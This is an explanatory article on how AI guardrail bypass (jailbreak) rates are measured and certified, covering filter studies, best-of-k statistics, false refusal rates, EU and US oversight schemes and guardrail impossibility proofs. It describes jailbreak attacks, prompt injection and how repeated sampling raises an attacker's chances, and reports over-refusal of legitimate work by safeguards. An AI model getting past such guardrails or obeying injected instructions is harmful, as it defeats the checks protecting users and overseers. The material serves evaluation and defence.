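# Measuring how often AI guardrails are bypassed: one-time certification and continuous evaluation

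## What a guardrail bypass rate counts

A large language model writes text, and increasingly operates software, in response to instructions called prompts. The companies that run these models prohibit some outputs, such as instructions for making weapons. A guardrail is any measure they take to stop prohibited outputs. A bypass occurs when a prohibited output gets past the guardrails, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to cause a bypass. The bypass rate is the share of tests that end in a bypass. Research papers usually call it the attack success rate (ASR).

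Developers publish bypass rates when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare models, attacks and defences. A bypass rate depends on the model, but also on which guardrails the testers switched on, which requests they sent, how many times they sent each one, and who or what judged the replies.

### The layers of a guarded system

One guardrail is built into the model. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to decline prohibited requests, and these trained refusals are part of the model wherever it is used. Most other guardrails are separate software around the model. An input filter reads each prompt and blocks the ones it classes as harmful before they reach the model. An output filter does the same with each reply before it reaches the user. Many of these filters are themselves language models. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a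 survey of external guardrails, also includes a group that inspects the model's internal activity during generation.

Models that can take actions also need limits on their tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes one such limit in Codex, the company's coding agent. A second model reviews certain commands that would run outside a sealed workspace and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post from the same week, also lists offline detection among the safeguards. Because this detection happens after the exchange, it may stop a repeat offender but does not lower the bypass rate for single exchanges.

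A test can cover all of these layers or only some. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests for Astra without the classifiers it uses in production, and warns in the system card that the results measure one layer. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure only the models' trained refusals. Someone attacking the product would also have to get past the classifiers.

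Suppose 30 of 100 jailbreaks draw a harmful reply from a model on its own, and a filter catches 27 of those 30. The model's bypass rate is 30%, and the rate for the whole system is 3%. Evaluators have to test the model and filter together to find the system's rate, because they can't calculate it from the model's rate and the filter's general catch rate. The prompts that get past the model may be unusually easy or unusually hard for the filter to catch.

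A bypass rate that identifies only the model by name may not show which safeguards and system prompt the tester used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Fable has extra safeguards in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, which only vetted users can reach directly, has looser ones. The card states which configuration Anthropic evaluated in each test. It also reports that safety instructions in the system prompt, the text an operator places before the user's, improved the handling of harmful requests on Anthropic's website.

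Not every added safeguard lowers the bypass rate. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared a guard model (a language model used as a filter) with six other safeguards. The study's main attacker succeeded in 74% of attempts with no safeguard and 3% with the guard model. With five of the other six safeguards, the attacker's success rate stayed within the margin of error of the undefended rate.

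### Jailbreaks against the full pipeline

Most jailbreak research has tested models without any filters. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025; published in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, July 2026), Xin, Chen and colleagues tested published attacks with filters in place. They pooled five existing test collections and removed requests that overlapped in meaning, which left 417 harmful prompts, each paired with a benign prompt on the same topic. They tested ten attacks, seven models and six filters, though not in every combination. GPT-4 decided whether each output counted as a bypass, a role called the "judge" that a person, a classifier or another model can also fill.

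They write the guarded system as a nested function of the prompt P:

$$\text{Filter}(\text{LLM}(\text{Filter}(P)))$$

The inner filter checks the prompt and the outer one checks the reply. A jailbreak succeeds only if neither filter flags anything and the judge finds that the output serves the harmful goal.

One automated attack got Mistral-7B, a small open model, to give harmful replies to 98% of the requests. With OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as the filter, only 1% of those attempts went unflagged. o3 and PromptGuard, the two filters that flagged the most, left under 5% unflagged across most combinations. Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overestimated how successful these attacks are in practice.

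Their "pass rate", however, counts every attempt that no filter flagged, whether or not the reply was harmful, so it is not quite a bypass rate. In one pairing of attack and model, 85% of the attempts passed the filter GradSafe, but the judge found no harmful replies, so the system's bypass rate was zero. Because a bypass has to be both unflagged and harmful, the bypass rate can't be higher than the pass rate. For o3, the pass rate is low enough to support their conclusion.

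This holds for these attacks but may not hold for others. Many of them target a model's trained refusals and are not designed to look innocent to a filter, but an attacker who knows about the filter can disguise the attack. The results also hint that the layers are not independent. Two Llama models resisted most of the attacks better than the other models, but the jailbreaks that worked on them were harder for the filters to detect.

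### One measurement, step by step

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) breaks a bypass measurement into five parts: a set of harmful requests, an attack that transforms them, a system with particular settings, a judge, and a rule for combining the judge's verdicts. A benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI, shows what goes into each part.

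Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested about 12,000 prompts on 12 systems. They kept a prompt only if at least two systems gave an unsafe reply, which is some evidence that it asks for something hazardous. They then ranked the remaining prompts by how many systems had answered safely, so that attacks would have safe behaviour to break. Two human reviewers picked 24 prompts in each of 11 hazard categories, 264 in all. This is a sensible way to build a test, but the resulting rates don't measure how often ordinary users encounter harmful output.

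The team then implemented twelve published attack techniques, eleven of which count in the results, and withheld the details so that developers could not train against them. Many techniques have several variants, so the team tested the variants on about 15 separate prompts and kept the ones that succeeded most often.

The team then sent each of eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) the 264 requests in plain form and a larger set of transformed versions, made by applying different attacks to the same requests. Every exchange was one prompt and one reply, with the same settings on both sides of each comparison.

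An automated judge scored each reply from 0 to 2 on two scales, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gives real help in carrying it out. In nine of the categories, a score of 2 on either scale makes the reply a violation, so a reply that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it still counts. In the privacy and sexual content categories, only the scale for real help applies. The judge makes mistakes often enough that Maple and colleagues advise against reading the rates as precise figures.

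Overall, 11.08% of replies to the plain requests were violations, compared with 18.65% of replies to the transformed ones. The attacks therefore added 7.57 percentage points. Without the plain requests for comparison, a reader might attribute the whole 18.65% to the attacks.

The rates behind the averages also vary widely by topic and type of attack. For violent crimes the rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, while for sexual content it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Role-play and template attacks, the most effective category, reached 35.7%, while several other categories stayed between 12% and 15%. A benchmark with a larger share of role-play attacks would presumably have produced a higher overall rate for the same eight models.

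The term "attack success rate" is used for two different ways of aggregating replies. Maple and colleagues divide the number of violating replies by the number of replies. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines the rate as a share of requests, and counts a request as a success if any of its replies passes the judge. The two rates are equal when each request gets one reply, but they can differ widely when requests get more than one.

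### Random replies and three ways to count them

A language model builds its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likely tokens. If the model gives token $i$ the raw score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ the probability of that token is

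$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the first word of a refusal is nine times as likely as the first word of a compliant answer at temperature 1, and no other first words are possible, the reply starts as a refusal 90% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the odds are squared, to 81 to 1, and the reply starts as a refusal 98.8% of the time. At temperature 2 the odds fall to their square root, 3 to 1, and the figure is 75%. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of picking the most likely word approaches 100%. Testers sometimes set the temperature to zero to get stable results, but real systems often use higher temperatures. Ollama, a program for running open-weight models, defaults to 0.8, and Nguyen and colleagues used that value when they drew 100 replies to each of 50 unaltered requests.

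Once each request has several replies, a tester can report at least three rates. The one-shot rate is the bypass rate when each harmful request is tried once. The best-of-k rate is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of k tries succeeds. The all-k rate is the share for which every one of k tries succeeds. Suppose a tester sends three requests ten times each:

| Request | Harmful replies out of 10 | At least one harmful? | All ten harmful? |
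|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | No | No |
| B | 1 | Yes | No |
| C | 9 | Yes | No |
| All three | 10 of 30 replies (33%) | 2 of 3 requests (67%) | 0 of 3 requests (0%) |

The share of harmful replies, 33%, is the best estimate of the one-shot rate. The best-of-10 rate is 67% and the all-10 rate is 0%. All three figures correctly describe the same thirty replies.

The one-shot rate measures how often a single attempt gets through. The best-of-k rate is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying, because that attacker needs only one success. The all-k rate measures how dependable a bypass is; here even request C, which nearly always works, fails once. The value of k has to be reported with the rate, because more attempts give more chances to get through.

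Developers report versions of these measures. For some of its Astra tests, OpenAI gives a defender success rate, which counts a success only if the model resists all n attempts, so it equals 100% minus the best-of-n rate. The card also reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra ran with its safeguards enabled in these tests but not in the card's jailbreak tests, so even figures from the same document may cover different layers.

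Confusing the rates has led to doubtful conclusions. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined an earlier study that reported bypass rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another, and concluded that the first was more effective. The 89% rate was based on 392 replies per request, while the 31% rate was based on one reply per request.

They also tested how temperature affects each rate. They put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 combinations of temperature and related settings, and drew 49 replies to each request under each combination. The one-shot rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate, calculated from the same replies, climbed as the temperature rose. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed but moved others from practically no chance to a small one, so the average barely changed. Over 49 tries,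 a small chance per try becomes a much larger chance of at least one success, so more requests ended up like B in the table and fewer like A. A tester who reports only the one-shot rate could conclude that temperature hardly matters, which would be false for an attacker who keeps trying.

### Why the rate needs a false refusal rate beside it

A filter that blocks every prompt has a bypass rate of zero, but it is useless. As Maple and colleagues write, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". So a bypass rate needs to be reported with the false refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that the guardrails block.

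The filter study by Xin and colleagues contains an almost perfect example, and the table below compares its six filters. The jailbreak column covers the automated attack on Mistral-7B. The other two columns cover the harmful prompts and their benign counterparts without an attack.

| Filter | Jailbreak attempts left unflagged | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
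| o3 | 1% | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| LlamaGuard | 8% | 96% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 11% | 97% | 12% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 28% | 77% | 5% |
| InjecGuard | 55% | 47% | 6% |

At the threshold used in the study, PromptGuard flagged every benign prompt, so it could not distinguish benign prompts from jailbreaks. Its low pass rates therefore don't show that it is a good filter, although it would rank among the best two on jailbreaks alone. LlamaGuard let more jailbreaks through but classified 95% of the plain prompts correctly.

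Because most requests to a real service are legitimate, even a low false refusal rate can block many of them. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a filter with LlamaGuard's rates would block about 62 legitimate requests for every harmful one it stopped. The ratio would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, because the study's benign prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones and few everyday requests do. For example, the study pairs a request for a poem about the Holocaust with a request for a poem glorifying it.

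Developers now tend to report how their models handle both harmful and benign requests. For Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, Anthropic published the rates of harmless replies to harmful requests and of over-refusal on benign ones. Developers also acknowledge that their safeguards block some legitimate use. Anthropic writes that Fable 5.1's classifiers will continue to block some benign uses because the model's greater skill at cyberattacks called for a wider safety margin. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at launch, including defensive security work. A lower bypass rate in a new release may therefore reflect a better guardrail or just a stricter one, and readers need the false refusal rate to tell which.

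### Certificates and continuous evaluation

A regulator or a customer who receives such rates has to decide how long to rely on them. One approach is to issue a certificate that a named version of a system met a stated standard when it was tested. The standard might be a best-of-10 bypass rate below 5% on an agreed set of requests, with a false refusal rate below 2%, for one model with one set of filters and settings. The alternative is continuous evaluation, which means repeating the tests on a schedule and after changes to the system, with rules for what happens when results worsen.

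The dispute is over whether one sufficiently careful certification can support a claim of safety, or whether its evidence goes out of date so quickly that only continued testing can. More trials within one evaluation can account for randomness in the model's replies, so the argument for repeating the evaluation depends on changes in the deployed system and in the attacks against it.

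## The case for certifying a fixed version before release

Manufacturers must show regulators that a new type of aircraft or a new drug meets a stated standard before airlines can fly it or pharmacists can sell it. Under certification, an AI developer would similarly freeze one version of a system with its guardrails and could release it only if a test showed a low enough bypass rate.

Certifying a fixed version gives other people a claim they can act on. Suppose version 4.2 of a chatbot, with its standard filters, is certified to have a one-shot bypass rate below 1% on a defined class of requests. A hospital can write that claim into a purchase contract, and a regulator can make it a condition of sale. If something goes wrong, a court can ask whether the claim was true on the day the hospital bought the product. A rate that changes every week is harder to use, because the buyer and seller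 would first have to agree on which week's figure counted.

The certificate's claim concerns one version, so releasing a new version doesn't make it false. The new version has no certificate until somebody tests it. Drift is a problem for buyers, who may not know which version they are using, but the terms of the certificate can require the developer to keep the version fixed and disclose changes.

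Timing is probably the best argument for testing before release. If a chatbot starts giving out instructions for growing a pathogen in its first week, an evaluation at the end of the month will find the weakness only after the instructions have spread. Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model, because people keep the copies they have downloaded, so the test before release is the last chance for anyone to decide against releasing it.

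A pass mark that everyone accepted in advance also makes it harder for the developer to dispute a bad result. When results arrive every week, a team that wants to protect its product can dismiss each small rise in the bypass rate as noise.

### Zero failures in n trials

Random replies don't prevent certification. Testing a fuse destroys it, so a manufacturer blows a random sample from each batch and infers the failure rate of the rest, without having to predict which fuses will fail. A guardrail tester likewise needs to know only how often bypasses happen.

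Let $p$ be the chance that a single trial ends in a bypass. The chance that $n$ independent trials all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were large, a long clean run would be a remarkable coincidence, so a clean run is evidence that $p$ is small. The usual convention is to rule out every value of $p$ for which a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the upper bound:

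$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three.

| Independent trials, all clean | Upper bound on the bypass rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 72 | 4.1% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 720 | 0.42% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

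At 95% confidence, 300 trials without a bypass support the claim that the true bypass rate is below 1%, while supporting a claim of "below one in a million" takes about three million. The 95% means that a system whose true rate is 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a bypass. It does not mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of being below 1%. That probability also depends on how good such systems usually are.

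Whether a 1% bypass rate is good enough depends on the harm. If people sent a service 100,000 requests a month for help with a weapon, a 1% rate would let 1,000 of them succeed. For the worst outputs, a certifier might want a bound closer to one in a million, which would require a test ten thousand times larger.

Good systems can fail under the zero-failure rule. A system with a true bypass rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, would still have at least one bypass in 300 trials about 26% of the time. The certifier can reduce this risk by running a longer test that allows one bypass. A result of at most one bypass in 473 trials also supports the claim that the rate is below 1%, and the same system would fail that test only about 8% of the time.

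The certifier has to choose the rule before the test starts and count every attempt. A system with a true bypass rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a bypass. If its developer could take the test ten times and submit the best result, that chance would rise to about 40%.

### Trials that are not independent

The formula requires independent trials, but testers often run the same scenario several times. Suppose a tester runs 72 scenarios ten times each and sees no bypass. If all 720 runs are independent, the upper bound on the bypass rate is 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always give the same result, nine of them add no information, so the tester effectively has 72 trials and the bound is 4.1%.

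The truth will usually lie somewhere between. Survey statisticians use a correction for this, in which $m$ is the number of runs per scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 720 runs provide about as much information as 131 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 2.3%. The tester can't estimate the correlation from a test with no bypasses, because the results look the same whether or not the runs were independent. The tester has to use a value from earlier tests that did produce bypasses, or assume the worst case.

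If the tester drew the 72 scenarios at random, the worst-case bound of 4.1% on the best-of-10 rate is valid however correlated the runs are. It also covers the one-shot rate, which can't be higher than the best-of-10 rate. A certifier who wants a tighter bound should therefore add scenarios before adding runs. Running 300 different scenarios once each supports a claim of "below 1%" more safely than running 72 scenarios ten times each, and takes fewer than half as many trials.

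Rewording a question doesn't produce an independent trial either. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote 30 questions for each of two tests of model behaviour and paraphrased each question six ways, giving 180 prompts per test. Because answers to paraphrases of one question tend to agree, Kaplan treats the question as the independent unit in the statistical analysis. For a certifier, a clean result on 180 independent prompts would give a bound of 1.7%, but a clean result on 30 independent questions would give 9.5%.

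The sample also has to come from the population that the certificate describes. The requests in the MLCommons benchmark were hand-picked, so applying the formula to a clean result there wouldn't give a bound on the bypass rate for everything users might ask. Adaptive attackers are a harder case, because they look for the prompts that the sample missed.

The certificate should also state the model's sampling settings. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, found that seemingly minor changes to these settings could greatly alter how vulnerable a model was. They define a question that a tester could certify for a single prompt: can this model, with these settings, give a harmful reply whose probability exceeds a stated threshold? If their search finds one such reply, the answer is yes, but a search that finds none covers only the replies it examined.

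### Certifying with an imperfect judge

All these bounds assume that the tester knows which replies were bypasses. People can read 300 replies, but very large tests will need a classifier or another model as the judge, and its mistakes carry over into the certificate. If the judge never flags a harmless reply but misses 40% of bypasses, a system with a true bypass rate of 8% would have a measured rate of 4.8% and pass a 5% standard.

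In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a certification test that allows for such mistakes. The test initially assumes that the system does not meet the standard, meaning that its true failure rate is at or above some tolerance. The certifier issues the certificate only if the results would be very unlikely under that assumption. The certifier decides beforehand how unlikely they must be, and Feng and colleagues use 5%.

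The test needs two random samples of replies, one small and one large. People and the judge both label the small sample, and comparing their labels shows how often the judge catches a real failure and how often it raises a false alarm. Only the judge labels the large sample. The certifier calculates what share of replies this judge would flag if the system's failure rate were exactly at the tolerance, then sets the pass mark somewhat below that share to allow for chance in both samples.

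A hypothetical example shows the size of the adjustments. The tolerance is 5%. People label 1,000 replies and find 40 bypasses and 960 harmless replies. The judge catches 90% of the bypasses and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless replies. It then labels another 10,000 replies by itself.

For a system exactly at the tolerance, this judge would flag 6.4% of replies on average, with 4.5 points from real bypasses and 1.9 from false alarms. Allowing for chance among the 10,000 replies lowers the pass mark to 6.0%. It drops again to 5.5% because the judge's error rates are only estimates from the small sample. Feng and colleagues call this second drop the "oracle gap", and more human labels would shrink it. A system with a true bypass rate of 4% would have about 5.5% of its replies flagged on average, so it would pass about half the time.

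Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on three public datasets. On two of the datasets, small language models classified toxic comments or hate speech, and on the third, the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca-7B replied to prompts. The rate of false certificates stayed at about the intended 5%. The method certified good systems more often than a test using only the human labels when the judge was accurate, but less often when the judge was poor. A rival method, prediction-powered inference, combines the same two samples without modelling the judge's errors, and it usually certified more of the good systems. Feng and colleagues accept certifying fewer good systems because their method also shows how good the judge is.

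The results are less reassuring for very low bypass rates. The main simulation used a tolerance of 25%, which is far too loose for dangerous outputs. The 5% guarantee is approximate, and Feng and colleagues warn that the approximation may be less precise when failures are rare.

The judge's false alarms also matter more when bypasses are rare. Suppose the true bypass rate is 0.5%, the tolerance is 1% and the judge catches 90% of bypasses. Under the condition that Feng and colleagues derive, the judge helps only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 0.2% of harmless replies. If it wrongly flags more than that, the certifier would do better with the human labels alone. Few judges are likely to be that accurate on jailbreak replies, where even people disagree about what counts as harmful.

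So the method makes certification practical at a tolerance of several per cent if the judge is good, but not at a tolerance below one in a million. Feng and colleagues caution against "over-reliance on statistical certificates in high-stakes settings without complementary safeguards".

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed legal example of certification before sale. Before selling a high-risk AI system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A system can be high-risk because of its use, as in biometrics, hiring or law enforcement, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as machinery. The requirements cover robustness and cybersecurity but set no maximum bypass rate. A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk by default. A separate chapter on general-purpose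 models requires developers of the most capable ones to carry out adversarial tests but not to obtain a certificate.

Fewer systems also need an outside check than the word "certification" suggests. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, which reproduces the Act's rules on conformity assessment, providers in seven of the eight listed areas of use assess themselves through "internal control". In the eighth, biometrics, providers can do the same only after fully applying official standards or specifications. Otherwise a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority, must examine the provider's quality management and technical documentation. For AI inside regulated products, the provider follows the procedure already set by the law on that product. A buyer may therefore be relying on the provider's own declaration. That declaration is a definite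 claim that a court can examine, but it is weaker evidence than an independent test.

Under the Act, a "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment, even if the modified system stays with its current customer. The Act's explanation of this rule, on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example and extends the rule to any change that may affect compliance. Replacing the filter around a chatbot in a high-risk system could well qualify.

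As an exception, changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider described them in advance and the original assessment covered them. This sensibly avoids a new assessment after every small update, but it relies heavily on how well the provider predicted the system's behaviour.

The Act already combines testing before release with monitoring afterwards. Under Article 44, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for the listed uses and five years for regulated products, and the notified body can extend it only after a reassessment. While the certificate is valid, the notified body must periodically audit the provider's quality management and may run further tests on the system. Article 72 also requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as the system is in use.

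Little of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Among its reasons for amending the Act, the regulation cites delays in preparing the technical standards and in setting up national arrangements for conformity assessment. These delays are a practical weakness in the case for certification, because a tester can't certify a system against an unfinished standard.

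### A legal test for guardrails without a certificate

The same amendment added a ban that is more relevant to bypass rates. Since 2 December 2026, it has applied to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers may not sell a system made for that purpose. They also may not sell one for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" the output and to correct misuse.

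The European Union regulation lists refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters and limits on use as possible safeguards. The safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the prohibited output, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get around them. Repeated trials are the obvious way to test whether terms like "reproducible" and "reliably" apply, but the regulation sets no numerical threshold. A provider whose system produced one prohibited image in 10,000 attempts could not tell from the text whether its safeguards were sufficient.

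A test before release would help this provider, but it couldn't show that the provider will remain compliant. Under the regulation, safeguards are adequate only if they match the state of the art, which advances while the product stays the same. The duty to correct observed or reported misuse also begins only once people are using the system.

### Outside auditors under the White House accord

The United States has no comparable law for frontier models, the most capable ones, but it has a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the agreement creates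 no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

The signatories promised four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. The auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the clause quoted in The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

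This differs from a certificate for a named version. The auditor examines a company's controls during training and deployment and judges them against what the company intended. Two companies could pass even if their models had very different bypass rates. The companies have promised minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, which may narrow the gap if the standards include common tests.

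The auditor clause sets no interval between assessments. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement as saying that auditors will "monitor model safety", and monitoring suggests more than one assessment. Even so, a company could meet the published dates and release new models before receiving an audit report.

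### Renewal rules in private schemes

Private certification schemes specify more clearly how often systems or organisations must be reassessed. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Certificates for this type of management standard normally last three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. They cover the organisation's processes, such as how it assesses risks and handles incidents, so a company can hold one without showing any particular bypass rate. AIUC-1, a newer scheme for AI agents, is closer to guardrail testing, with a yearly certificate and quarterly technical tests.

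Permanent certificates are rare, and the dispute is over how often to renew a certificate and what should trigger an early retest. A fixed interval is simple to enforce and gives the buyer an expiry date, but it does not adjust to events between tests. Four years may suit a biometric gate at an airport, but a chatbot's developer might replace the model several times in that period. Even an annual audit could fall just before a major change.

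A rule based on changes avoids that problem if someone can tell which changes matter. The provider usually sees a change first and has a commercial reason to call it minor. An adjustment to a filter's threshold might look trivial in a change log but double the bypass rate. The certifier could ask for a short retest after every change to the model, filters or system prompt, and a full assessment only if the retest found a difference.

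Even a strict rule of this kind would miss a new jailbreak that gets past an unchanged system. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification is a change to the system, so the jailbreak would not trigger another conformity assessment. The provider's post-market monitoring might detect it, but the certificate would stay valid unless the notified body intervened. To cover this case, the certificate could list outside events as grounds for a retest, such as the publication of an attack that works on similar guardrails.

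## The case for evaluating continuously

A certificate that makes new attacks grounds for a retest works only if the certifier hears about them. Someone who finds a new jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret and may use it for months before anyone publishes it. Supporters of continuous evaluation therefore want developers to keep searching for weaknesses as long as a system is in use.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, a government agency that develops measurement standards, took this position in a statement of 9 June 2026. It called for a move away from a "one and done" security model, in which a developer secures a system once and then relies on that work. NIST proposes three elements in its place:

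- Red teams, who attack a system on the defender's behalf, search constantly for new jailbreaks so that they find them before real attackers do.
- The developer keeps updating the guardrails against whatever the red teams discover.
- The organisation plans to limit the damage and recover quickly "when, not if" a bypass occurs.

A certified bypass rate does not measure the third element, resilience. For example, a hospital could restrict its chatbot to one patient's records at a time, so that a successful jailbreak would expose one file instead of thousands. That restriction would help even if the red teams had missed the jailbreak.

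AI systems need continuous evaluation because they take human language as input, according to Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST. Attackers have often needed the resources of a nation state to find and use an unknown flaw in conventional software. With a language model, they can phrase the same harmful request in practically unlimited ways, and a finite set of rules has to handle all of them. Vassilev says that nobody can claim to be "robust against all adversarial prompt attacks", and that defenders "have to commit to a constant search for weaknesses". NIST cites a mathematical proof by Vassilev to support this view.

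### Vassilev's theorem, step by step

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, adapts a result in logic to guardrails. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent list of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements that nobody can prove from it. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. A short program can print a million zeros, but a million random digits usually need a program about as long as the digits.

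The theorem relies on four definitions:

- The policy $\Pi$ determines which prompts an organisation blocks.
- $\Omega$ is the set of all possible prompts. Vassilev first assumes an ideal system with no limit on computing power or the length of a prompt, so this set is infinite.
- $\Gamma_\Pi$ is the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks".
- The checker $C_\Pi(T,p)$ represents the guardrails. It takes a claim $T$ and a possible proof $p$, and returns 1 if and only if $T$ is true and $p$ is a proof of it that the checker can verify.

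The theorem is that for any checker there is a true claim $T$ such that

$$C_\Pi(T,p) \neq 1 \quad \text{for every } p$$

In other words, the checker can't confirm this claim, whatever proof anyone offers. The argument runs as follows:

1. The set of blocked prompts is infinite. If it were finite, it would have a longest member. Adding a harmless sentence to the front of that prompt would give a longer one that is still unacceptable, which is a contradiction.
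2. Choose a large number $n$. For each blocked prompt $x$, let $T$ be the claim "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". There are only finitely many programs of $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The claim is therefore true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Now write a program that goes through the blocked prompts and the possible proofs in order of length. It outputs the first $x$ for which the checker accepts a proof of $T$.
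4. This program is short. The number $n$ appears in it once and takes up about $\log_2 n$ bits. If $n$ is a million and the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the whole program is about 10,020 bits long.
5. If the program ever found such a proof, it would output $x$, even though the checker had just verified that no program this short can do so. The checker accepts only true claims, so the program never finds a proof, and the true claims from step 2 remain unconfirmed.

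### From an unprovable claim to a jailbreak

Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts "will evade any policy" doesn't follow from the proof, because the claim that the checker can't confirm is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. A keyword filter can block a prompt containing a banned phrase without proving anything about the programs that print it. The prompts in the proof also come from the set that the policy already blocks. The search in step 3 has to recognise those prompts, and a program that can do that is already a working filter for them.

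*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines an exact guard as a program that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. It proves that if a model can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can determine for every output whether it is forbidden.

Some policies, such as a ban on a list of phrases, are decidable, but a ban on all code that would ever take a harmful action when run is undecidable because no program can predict the behaviour of every other program. Every guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes, which may be bypasses, false refusals or both.

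This limit doesn't apply to all guardrails. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on named actions, without predicting what a program will do, if it observes every action and can stop each one before it happens. For example, a monitor could enforce a rule that an agent may never send a payment. A tester who had verified this guardrail once would have little reason to verify it again until somebody changed the software around it.

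A guardrail that refuses everything is another exception, since it has no bypasses. Vassilev's definition of the checker excludes such a guardrail with the words "if and only if", which mean that the checker may confirm only true claims. A guardrail that refuses everything in effect confirms that every prompt is unacceptable, which is false for harmless prompts.

This exclusion matters little in practice, but it means that Vassilev's remark that some prompt can potentially defeat "any defensive infrastructure" is too broad. Such an impossibility result can apply only to guardrails that must also let legitimate requests through. Amer and colleagues show that, for an undecidable policy, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

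Real systems also limit prompt length, and Vassilev proves a second version of the theorem for them. A length limit makes the set of prompts finite. Once someone has settled which prompts are harmful, a complete list of them exists in principle, and a filter using that list would never make a mistake. Amer and colleagues make the same point about outputs of limited length.

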